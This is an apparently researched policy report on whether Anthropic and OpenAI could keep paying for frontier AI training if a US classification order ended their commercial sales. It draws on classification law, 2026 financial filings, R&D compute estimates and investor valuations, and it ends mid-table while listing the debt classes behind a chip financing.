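# Could Frontier AI Developers Pay for Training if Classification Ended Their Commercial Sales?

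## What frontier developers sell, what they spend, and what classification would stop

Frontier models are the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. The few companies that train them are called frontier developers. In the United States, they include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory inside Google's parent company, Alphabet. All of them sell access to their models. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have no parent company, pay for the next model with income from those sales and with capital from investors who expect that income to grow.

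Classification would interrupt this. It is a legal order restricting information, here a model and its technical details, to people the government has cleared. The United States has long treated the design of nuclear weapons this way, and some writers on AI policy have proposed the same for dangerous AI. Ordinary customers could no longer use a classified model, so its developer would lose those sales. Whether the developer could still pay for training depends on how much of the bill customers cover now, how long its cash and contracts would last without them, and whether the government would pay instead. If the money ran out, a competitor with weaker security might take over the frontier, which would make the most capable models easier to steal.

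### How a developer makes and sells a model

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips adjust these numbers until the model predicts text well, and then until it does useful tasks well. The developer pays for each run once, however many people later use the model.

The final training run is only part of the expense of developing a model. Before it, researchers test designs on small models, abandon some runs halfway and repeat others. R&D compute means all the computing used to develop models, including these experiments and failures as well as the final runs. A company that could afford one last big run but not the experiments for the next one would soon stop being a frontier developer.

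Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. Its cost rises with use because every answer takes up chip time. A developer that lost its customers would therefore lose some of its costs along with its revenue, but not all of them. *The finances of AI*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Most of that money is spent before the data centre serves any customers, and switching the machines off recovers very little of it. Either the developer or the company that rents it the chips has to bear the loss.

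Developers sell access to their models in two main ways. Consumers use an app, either free or for a monthly subscription with usage limits. Businesses often connect their own software to the developer's servers through an API (application programming interface) and pay for each token, a word or fragment of a word, that the model reads or writes. Many firms also buy subscriptions for their staff. In all these arrangements, the model's weights (its learned parameters) stay on servers that the developer or its cloud provider controls, and customers receive only the model's answers. Open-weight models are different, since anyone can download their weights and run them.

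Developers can also earn from models less directly. Epoch AI counted five streams of revenue at China's leading AI firms: consumer apps, access to models, projects for businesses and governments, licence fees, and indirect earnings through cloud services and advertising. Indirect earnings come most easily to a developer inside a larger group. Google, for example, can put a model into its search engine and earn from the advertisements without charging for the model. A classification order would stop that use too, but Alphabet would still have the search engine and could fund Google DeepMind from other profits for as long as its managers and shareholders thought it worthwhile. Anthropic and OpenAI have no older business that could pay for training, so this report's question mostly concerns them.

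### How a privately built model could become classified

Most official secrets in the United States fall under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), and federal rules in force in August 2026 still relied on it. The order sets four conditions. First, an official with the authority to classify must make the decision. Second, the information must belong to one of eight categories. Third, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do to national security. Fourth, the information must be owned, controlled or produced by the government, or produced for it. A frontier model could probably meet the first three conditions, because the categories include scientific and technological matters relating to national security. But a model that a company trains for itself with its own money does not meet the fourth.

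"Control" is the loosest of these words, and the 2009 order does not define it. An earlier White House order defined it as the authority of the agency that originates information to regulate access to it. Under that definition, the government cannot gain control of a company's model merely by examining it, as federal agencies already do. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models before and after release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, added a voluntary framework through which developers can show the government their strongest models up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. It calls for protecting the developer's intellectual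 property, which is hard to reconcile with a transfer of control. The order also sets up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The government produces those measurements and can keep them secret while the model stays on sale.

A developer could bring classification on itself by accepting a government contract. If an agency pays a developer to train a model, the developer has produced it for the government and the 2009 order applies. The order also applies if a developer uses secret data to adapt a commercial model for an agency, although the ordinary version would remain the company's own. A contractor that originates information it believes needs classifying must protect it and pass it to the relevant agency, which then has 30 days to decide.

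Nuclear information follows another rule. Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946 to continue the wartime bomb project's controls on information, according to *Security Classification of Information*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website. The Act created a category called Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *What is the purpose of this part?*, defines this as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has since released. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because it is restricted without an official having to classify it, no matter who produced it.

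Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *How is information initially determined to be RD?*, only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and they must do so in writing and with a public notice. They have seldom done so, and the cases FAS has reported all involved nuclear physics. FAS first reported a single case, then corrected itself after a director of the Energy Department's classification office remembered another, which involved a technique for separating isotopes with lasers, and a former director recalled laser fusion technology from a private company, KMS Fusion, in the early 1970s.

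In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson argue that an AI model could also be born secret, in part. They reason from a 1979 case in which the Energy Department sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had drawn on interviews and public material, but the judge still granted a preliminary injunction. Zhang and Henderson infer that a model that assembles a bomb design from public sources may also be communicating Restricted Data. They think the weights of an open-weight model might themselves be secret if anyone could extract the design from them. If a developer keeps the weights and can filter the answers, perhaps only the answers that reveal the design would be secret.

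The argument rests on one preliminary ruling that does not bind other courts. Even if the argument is right, it threatens little of what Anthropic and OpenAI sell. A developer that reliably blocked nuclear weapons questions could keep selling everything else, and skill at hacking or AI research, however dangerous, is not data about atomic weapons. Sales would be at risk if those filters failed. Zhang and Henderson call present safeguards "fairly porous" and suggest there may already be a hard stop to releasing certain capable models.

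Patent law offers a third, narrow route. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if a defence or other designated agency judges that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office must order the applicant to keep the invention secret. FAS figures show 6,471 such orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024. Over the five years to 2024 the patent office imposed 674 new orders, including 76 on private inventors, none of them in the last year. Nestor (2026) explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that the vast majority of orders concern people who work for the government or under contract to it. The Act lets inventors ask for compensation, though Nestor describes that right as theoretical. An AI developer can avoid an order by keeping a training method as a trade secret instead of applying for a patent. Even if the developer did apply, an order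 on one method would not normally take a whole model off the market.

So none of the three gives the government a general power to classify a commercial model today. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the government has no standing authority to classify AI research either, and that Congress would have to create one. Their conclusion carries more weight because they are sympathetic to strict controls. They do allow that emergency powers might let the government restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency.

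The First Amendment would limit some parts of a new law more than others. Courts would treat a ban on publishing research as a prior restraint, so the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher think that the algorithms people write and discuss probably count as protected speech, while weights probably do not, because they instruct a machine and don't convey ideas between people. They also expect courts to accept a licensing system for API access if it has proper procedural safeguards. If they are right, restrictions on sales, which would reduce developers' income, are more likely to survive in court than restrictions on publishing.

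The procedure affects how much warning a developer would get. Mark and Scher's timetable for an ordinary federal rule allows up to 90 days for White House review, 30 to 60 days for public comment, and up to 90 more days for a second review. A developer could therefore have seven or eight months to raise money or renegotiate contracts, not counting drafting time. But emergency rules and rules on military functions can skip the comment period, and Congress can waive the reviews.

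A narrow order might in principle keep a closed model's weights secret and still allow sales of its answers, since customers never see the weights. The rules of the White House order make this arrangement unlikely to last. The order allows access to classified information only for people with a "need-to-know", which it ties to a governmental function, and a bank that wants help with its software has no such function. It also treats material that generates classified information "in new form" as classified. It is unclear whether a model's everyday answers would fall under that phrase, but a cautious official would have a reason to think so, because rivals can train their own models on those answers, a practice known as distillation.

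### Export controls, licences and voluntary secrecy

Export controls also restrict technology for reasons of national security, but they work by nationality and destination. A company can normally keep selling a controlled product to Americans, and the product does not become secret. The controls also apply to goods that private firms develop with their own money, so the government does not need a contract with the firm first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) concludes that the Commerce Department most likely relied on export control law in June 2026, when the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. Such an order can still cut off Americans in practice. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, and they stayed unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp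 Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

A licence is different again, because it determines whether and when a product may go on sale. The June 2026 executive order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the voluntary framework and the export controls together amount to licensing. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had still not published the framework. A late licence delays a developer's revenue, but classification lasts much longer. Under the 2009 order, the default term is ten years if officials cannot set an earlier date, and they can extend it to 25. Restricted Data has no automatic end. By the time a classified model returned to the market, it would have almost no commercial value.

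Developers can also choose to withhold a model. Physicists did something similar before the atomic bomb project began, when Leo Szilard and others withheld papers from publication in 1940 so that German scientists would not learn from them, as Mark and Scher recount. A company that withholds a model can change its mind the next month, give a few chosen customers access, or tell investors a likely release date. Under a classification order, it would need the government's consent to do any of these things.

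### Three ways the sales could stop

How much money a developer would lose depends on which models and companies the order covered. Three cases span most of the range. In each, the developer could still sell to the government and cleared contractors.

In a full cut-off, a developer cannot sell any model commercially, old or new. This would almost certainly take a sweeping act of Congress, since it would withdraw products that people already use every day. It is the least likely case and the simplest to calculate.

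A frontier-only cut-off would classify new models and leave older ones on sale. Lawmakers would need a threshold, and the June 2026 order offers a starting point. Under that order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". At first the developer would lose none of its existing products. Its losses would grow as those models aged and customers switched to better ones, if any were still on sale.

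In a single-company cut-off, the government restricts one developer but not its rivals. This could happen if one company signs a contract that the others refuse, or if an order singles out a model with some unusual ability. Both the 2009 order and the Energy Department's rules forbid officials to classify information in order to restrain competition. But they prohibit only that motive, so the restricted company could still lose its customers to competitors within weeks if the order had a sound security reason.

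## How sales pay for research and training

Anthropic's customers now pay for nearly everything the company does, including its research, while OpenAI's customers pay for only part of what it does. Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders had to estimate how much of a frontier developer's costs its customers covered. Anthropic then applied to list its shares on a stock exchange, which required it to publish its accounts. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26 and added the third quarter in an amended version a week later. OpenAI's accounts became public through journalists.

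### From revenue to surplus

Epoch AI broke down Anthropic's 2025 spending using the company's own projections as of December, which the news site The Information had reported. Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion and inference costs of $2.7 billion. That left $1.8 billion, for a gross margin (the share of revenue left after paying the direct cost of serving customers) of 40%. R&D compute cost $4.1 billion, more than twice what was left, and staff and everything else cost another $2.9 billion. Total spending was therefore $9.7 billion, and Anthropic used investors' money to cover the $5.2 billion shortfall.

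In 2025, customers' payments covered the cost of answering their queries and at most 44% of R&D compute. By the spring of 2026, they covered all of the R&D compute. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times the figure a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). In the second quarter, it took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). That is $2.08 of revenue for each dollar of compute, up from about 67 cents in the last quarter of 2025.

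Tully describes the $5.6 billion as the cost of the data centres that run Anthropic's models, but it very probably includes R&D compute as well as inference. Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was about $1.9 billion, or 67 cents for each dollar it spent on compute, so its compute for those three months cost about $2.9 billion. That is more than Epoch AI's figure for inference in the whole year, so it must have included R&D compute. Customers paid Anthropic enough to cover the $5.6 billion twice.

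The quarterly results, in billions of dollars, show how quickly this changed. Some first-quarter figures are the half-year total minus the second-quarter figure.

| Anthropic, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Adjusted operating income | −0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

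Anthropic's adjusted operating income is its revenue minus its running costs, not counting the shares it gives staff as pay or some non-cash charitable donations. On this measure, the company made $1.62 billion in the first half of 2026. With those costs included, it lost $693 million. The adjusted figure is the better guide to how much money is available for training, because paying staff in shares uses no cash. But employees accept shares because they expect them to be worth something. If a classification order ended the company's growth, many would probably want more of their pay in cash, and the adjusted figure would then overstate the money available for training.

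Anthropic's operations also generated $3.93 billion in cash in the first half, after using $1.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Because the company rents most of its computers, it spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment, which left about $3.45 billion. Cash flow can exceed profit when customers pay in advance or when a company has not yet paid its suppliers. If some of Anthropic's surplus came from either source, that part would reverse once sales stopped.

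Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) points out that Anthropic counts the full price of those sales as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the part it receives from the cloud provider. The difference makes Anthropic look larger next to OpenAI, but it does not change Anthropic's profit or cash flow. It may also explain why one estimate implies direct costs larger than Anthropic's entire compute bill. Before the prospectus appeared, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, put Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%, which would mean direct costs of $6.5 billion. Either those costs include a large cut for the cloud platforms, or the margin estimate was too low.

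In the third quarter, the surplus shrank relative to compute spending. Revenue grew 47% to $17 billion, but *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion. Each dollar of compute thus brought in about $1.70, down from $2.08, partly because Anthropic paid more for some of it. *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. This time it needed more than it had booked, and it took a $5 billion charge related to hardware it bought at a premium. The operating loss was $567 million according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), or $536 million according to Deutscher. About $2 billion of the quarter's costs was a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations,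 so Anthropic still made money on the adjusted measure.

Growth in compute spending is the bigger pressure. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. You calculates that its compute spending grows about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Revenue must also quadruple each year to keep the margin steady. Even in a slow quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew 47%, a rate that would multiply it by 4.7 if it continued for a year, which is slightly more than needed. If sales stayed flat for a year while compute spending quadrupled, the compute bill would be more than twice Anthropic's revenue.

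### An $80 billion loss that took no cash

Many headlines about the prospectus gave the opposite impression, because Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Of this, $72.4 billion came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and may exchange the loan for shares worth $1 billion today. If the shares triple in value, the company owes shares worth $3 billion and records the $2 billion increase as a loss, although no money leaves the company. When the lender takes the shares, the other shareholders bear the cost because each then owns a smaller part of the business.

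Anthropic's paper loss was so large because investors had come to value the company much more highly. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the notes have in effect already turned into shares, so nobody is waiting for repayment.

The same item explains most of the $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter. Nolan attributes most of that loss to the notes, while Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, attributes it largely to computing costs. Nolan must be right, because compute is an operating cost and the operating loss for the quarter was below $600 million.

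### OpenAI's shortfall

OpenAI also reported a large net loss for 2025, of $60.4 billion, and it too had conversion rights on its books. But its operating loss was large as well. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the main figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the writer Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Nearly half of the spending went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute.

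*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), published by Epoch AI in collaboration with Exponential View, estimates OpenAI's 2025 spending from press reports and company statements. Inference cost about $8.8 billion, which left $4.3 billion, a gross margin of 33%. The R&D budget, including staff, was roughly $15 billion. Sales therefore covered less than a third of OpenAI's R&D, even before the company paid for marketing and administration.

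ChatGPT's free users account for much of the gap, since serving them took between 40% and 50% of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025. OpenAI hopes to earn money from them later, partly through advertisements, which Sevilla and colleagues think could add between $2 billion and $15 billion a year. In a full cut-off, OpenAI would at least no longer have to run the chips that serve free users.

OpenAI has grown quickly since then, but so has its spending. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI told investors that its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of September, according to 吕 (2026), *Anthropic营收增速下滑，AI股遭抛售*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Even if OpenAI had earned at that rate since January, its revenue would only have matched its compute bill, with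 nothing left for salaries, and it began the year at a run rate of around $20 billion.

OpenAI chose this shortfall, and its plans assume years of negative cash flow. It has presented its lead in compute to investors as an advantage over Anthropic, according to the newsletter writer taekim in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained in December 2025 of rivals who "pull the risk dial too far", and said in February that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some others. His caution helped produce the second-quarter surplus and probably led to the expensive short-notice purchases in the third quarter.

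If classification ended all commercial sales, Anthropic and OpenAI would both need outside money for all of their research. The change would be greater for Anthropic, because its sales pay for its research today, while OpenAI already needs outside money for most of its own.

### Where the R&D compute goes

A developer without customers would spend far less if it dropped everything except the final training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs for models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, and models that were never released.

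That was one company in one year, so Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, looked for others. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in January 2026. Both had also published most of their models, which let Denain and Wu estimate the cost of the final runs separately. The formula they used is simple:

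cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. For example, a training run might need 10²⁵ arithmetic operations on chips that can do at most about 10¹⁵ a second. If the chips average a quarter of that speed and each rents for $2 an hour, the run takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million.

Denain and Wu matched the spending in each period to the models released a quarter later, since developers pay for research months before a release. They found that final training runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40% of it comes from a single video model that could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without that model's family, the share drops to about 12%. The Z.ai figure covers only rented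 computers. OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much on R&D compute as either Chinese company, but final runs were a minority of the spending at all three.

So a developer that had lost its sales might still finish one more model, using ideas its researchers had already tested, long after it could no longer afford its research programme. Unlike a company at the frontier, which has nobody to copy, a company that only wants to catch up can skip some experiments by copying what has worked elsewhere. Denain and Wu suggest this as a reason for MiniMax's higher share.

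### Whether a model repays its development

Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, have both argued that each model earns back what it cost to develop. On this view, the companies lose money only because they are paying for the next, larger model. If that is true, a developer could stop after any generation and make an overall profit, and a frontier-only cut-off, which leaves older models on sale, would let it finish recovering money it had already spent.

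Sevilla and colleagues tested the claim on GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025 and replaced with GPT-5.2 on December 11. OpenAI does not report revenue for each model, so they counted all of its revenue during those four months. Monthly revenue had passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by December. They used an average of nearly $1.5 billion a month, or about $6 billion for the period. Inference cost about $4 billion, which left a gross profit of about $2 billion, a margin of around 30%.

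Other costs used up that profit. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI spent $1 billion on the staff who kept the products running, $0.5 billion on sales and marketing, and $0.2 billion on offices, lawyers and administration. By those estimates, OpenAI roughly broke even before research costs. It also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue under an earlier deal, which resulted in a loss.

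The cost of developing GPT-5 is harder to estimate, because a single research programme contributes to many models. Sevilla and colleagues counted only the four months between OpenAI's release of an earlier model, o3, in April and the launch of GPT-5, when OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D. Gross profit from the GPT-5 period was $2 billion, less than half of that spending. Sevilla and colleagues put the gross margin between 25% and 45%, and even at 45% the profit would have been only about $2.7 billion.

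Some of the $5 billion must have gone to projects unrelated to GPT-5, and some of what OpenAI learned will have helped later models, so the comparison may overstate what GPT-5 cost. It may also understate the cost, because work on GPT-5 may have begun before April. The result is best read as applying to the whole company, whose research over eight months cost much more than its sales could pay for. Epoch AI does business with both OpenAI and Anthropic, though neither company reviewed the analysis.

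OpenAI did not earn back the $5 billion mainly because GPT-5 had such a short life. At $2 billion every four months, earning it back would have taken ten months. OpenAI had only four months, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models to infrastructure that loses value very quickly, so the owner must earn from it before a competitor makes it obsolete.

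Anthropic's 2026 accounts are better evidence for Altman and Amodei's side. In the second quarter, Anthropic's sales paid for both inference and research on future models, which is more than the two executives had claimed. Whether a developer's sales can pay for its research seems to depend less on the technology than on how fast the developer chooses to expand and how many of its users pay.

### Revenue when a model falls behind

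A frontier-only or single-company cut-off would leave a developer selling models that are worse than the best available. How much revenue it would lose depends on how loyal its customers are, because contracts will not keep them for long. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes its revenue as "primarily consumption-based", and that much of it has no long-term commitment behind it. Customers pay for what they use and can use less the next month. The five largest accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so revenue could fall a lot if a few of them left or cut back. The cloud companies that handle nearly half of Anthropic's sales also compete with it for users.

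Anthropic's rise is the clearest sign that customers follow quality. Its run-rate revenue went from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. OpenAI, which had been far ahead, was then at just over $40 billion. You and Bye suggest that the acceleration began when AI coding agents became good enough for serious work, around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Tully notes that the number of businesses spending over $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from 950 to 11,900 in about a year.

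Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth then slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, estimated monthly revenue and concluded that it barely rose between July and September. He used the third-quarter total of $16.8 billion that the New York Times had reported in October, slightly below the $17 billion in the later filing. The July run-rate also suggests little growth. It was $65 billion a year, or $5.4 billion a month, which leaves an average of $5.8 billion a month for August and September. OpenAI's run-rate, meanwhile, rose from over $40 billion in late August to about $50 billion at the end of September.

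Mowshowitz thinks the main reason was that Anthropic's models had become less useful in practice relative to OpenAI's. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, some worried about data retention with Anthropic's strongest public model, and OpenAI's Astra impressed people. He mentions a claim that customers use less AI in the summer. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts also took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, and Nolan suggests that competitors' lower prices may have forced these reductions.

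Another possible explanation, unrelated to quality, is that Anthropic lacked the chips to serve everyone who wanted to pay. It was buying compute at a premium that quarter because it needed more than it had booked, which a company losing customers would not normally do. One quarter of figures is not enough to separate these causes, though OpenAI's growth over the same weeks makes a summer lull less likely. Customers turned away for lack of chips would have gone to the same rivals as customers who preferred a better model.

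Even so, Anthropic's revenue did not fall. OpenAI's revenue did not fall either when Anthropic overtook it, and its run-rate tripled in the year to August 2026. The market was growing so fast that falling behind slowed each company's growth but did not reduce its existing sales. Each was also only slightly behind and could release something better within months. Classification would remove that option, so a developer in a single-company cut-off would fall further behind with each release by its rivals. Neither company's experience shows how customers would respond after a year of that.

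A frontier-only cut-off would reduce sales much less if it bound every developer, because customers would have no newer model to switch to. You and Bye argue that revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because many people and firms have yet to adopt the existing ones. They say that if the two companies' combined revenue passed $300 billion a year and progress then froze in August 2027, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. That is a guess about adoption, and price competition among similar old models could reduce profits. Foreign and open-weight models would also escape an American order. Even so, older models would probably earn more than under a rule that covered only one developer.

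### Developers with another business to draw on

Google and Meta can both pay for training with income from their older businesses, so they can keep developing frontier models for years even if those models do not earn back their cost. Outsiders cannot draw up accounts for their AI laboratories like the ones above. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had computing power equivalent to between 1 million and 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. The range is wide because nobody outside Google knows how it divides its chips between the laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. The same uncertainty applies to Meta.

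The largest cloud and internet companies together expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's entire compute bill is under 6% of that.

But these companies have less to spare than they did. In June, Epoch AI calculated that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep building at the same pace. Much of the building also depends on AI sales, including sales of computing power to Anthropic, which has agreed to use several gigawatts of Google's chips. If classification stopped those sales, Google would lose a large customer and could be left with unrented chips, which Google DeepMind could use for training at little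 extra cost.

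## How expected sales bring in investors and lenders

Anthropic raised about $183 billion by selling new shares in May and November 2026, more than five times its revenue of about $33 billion for the first nine months of the year. Investors paid that much because they expected its sales to keep growing for years, and lenders provided tens of billions more for chips and buildings for the same reason. A classification order that stopped those sales could therefore also cost the company much larger sums from investors and lenders.

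A simple formula shows why growth matters so much to the price of a share. If a company's profits grow at a steady rate for ever, its value to an investor is:

value = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth rate)

Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year from a company that will make a profit of $1 billion next year. If its profits never grow, the company is worth $10 billion. If they grow 8% a year for ever, it is worth $50 billion. If an order then lowers the expected growth rate to 2%, the value drops to $12.5 billion, even if the company has not yet lost a customer. No real company grows at 8% for ever, so analysts use more elaborate versions of this calculation, but in those too, most of the value of a fast-growing company comes from profits that are many years away.

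### The share sales of 2026

Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, about 20 times its run-rate revenue of $47 billion that month (Anthropic, 2026). Of the $65 billion, $15 billion came from earlier commitments by large cloud companies. According to the investment site inter.capital, Amazon agreed in April to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more as Anthropic reached certain milestones, and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. If the milestones depend on sales, classification could also stop the rest of Amazon's investment.

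In November, Anthropic listed on Nasdaq at $83 a share. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) reports initial proceeds of $81.3 billion, the most any listing had raised at that stage. The $1.5 trillion valuation includes shares that staff and others have a right to receive later. The banks running the sale then bought extra shares, as their contract allowed, raising the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that, and existing shareholders who sold received the rest (Anthropic, 2026).

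Seven suppliers bought another $26 billion of shares directly from Anthropic: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. They will get some of this money back when Anthropic pays for chips and computing, which gives them a reason to invest that ordinary shareholders lack, but only as long as Anthropic keeps buying. Altogether, Anthropic raised $117.6 billion before fees, nearly seven times its third-quarter revenue, in exchange for only about 8% of the company.

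OpenAI has not yet listed on the stock market. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a funding round that opened in early November and could reach $20 billion. *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the round had brought in $15 billion by November 12. The company had already raised $122 billion in March, and it plans to list in 2027. A classification order before then could prevent it from raising any money on the stock market.

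Share prices can change much faster than sales. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The next week they touched $73.85, below the listing price (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). By early December they had closed at $119.68 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026). The law on what Anthropic may sell did not change during this time. A developer might get seven or eight months' notice of a federal rule, but investors would get the same notice, and few would buy new shares during those months at a price near the old one.

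### What a company with one customer is worth

At the listing price, investors valued Anthropic at about 22 times its annual sales, taking the third quarter's revenue of $17 billion and multiplying by four. OpenAI's latest valuation is 25 times its run-rate revenue. (On Anthropic's way of counting cloud sales, OpenAI's multiple would be somewhat lower.)

Large defence contractors are worth far less relative to their sales. At the end of 2024, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics had market values of 1.5 to 1.7 times their sales for the year. Defence shares have risen since, so two times sales is a fair round figure. These companies sell mainly to one government, which often negotiates prices based on the cost of the work. Their profits are usually around a tenth of sales, and their sales can grow only about as fast as the defence budget.

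If the government replaced the roughly $68 billion a year that Anthropic's customers now pay, and investors valued the company like a defence contractor, it would be worth about $136 billion, a fall of more than 90%. Selling 8% of the company would raise about $11 billion, compared with the $117.6 billion it raised in November. The $11 billion would pay for roughly three months of computing at the autumn 2026 rate. To match what it raised in November, Anthropic would have to sell about 86% of the company. These estimates are generous, because the government might buy much less than $68 billion's worth in a full cut-off.

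A company can sell largely to governments and still be valued highly. Palantir, a data-analysis company, earned a little over half of its 2024 revenue from governments, yet at the end of that year investors valued it at about 60 times its annual sales. They expected rapid growth, including in sales to businesses, which Palantir was free to make. A developer that could sell only to the government might still persuade investors that government spending on AI would multiply, but it would also have to persuade them that the government, as the only buyer, would let it keep a good part of the profit.

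Some analysts already think investors are paying too much. According to Constantin, the research firm New Constructs said in October that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion, close to the defence-contractor figure. If New Constructs is right, investors could stop buying shares even without a classification order, and much of the money that an order would cut off was never secure.

### How lenders paid for Anthropic's chips

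Anthropic also gets chips bought with other people's money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its run-rate revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders agreed to much of this debt in early 2026, before revenue rose sharply, so they were relying on customers that Anthropic did not have yet.

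The largest part is a $34.5 billion financing for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google develops with Broadcom. AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal, borrows the money from Blackstone, several banks and funds managed by the investment firm Apollo. It uses the loans to buy racks of chips, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the loans. If Anthropic stops paying rent, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

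The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive, so that lending never gets far ahead of delivery of the equipment that backs the debt. Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by the summer of 2027. If Anthropic's rent alone had to repay the full $34.5 billion in equal yearly payments, at an average interest rate of about 6%, the rent would be roughly $8 billion a year.

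There are three classes of debt, with different rates and different protection.

| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
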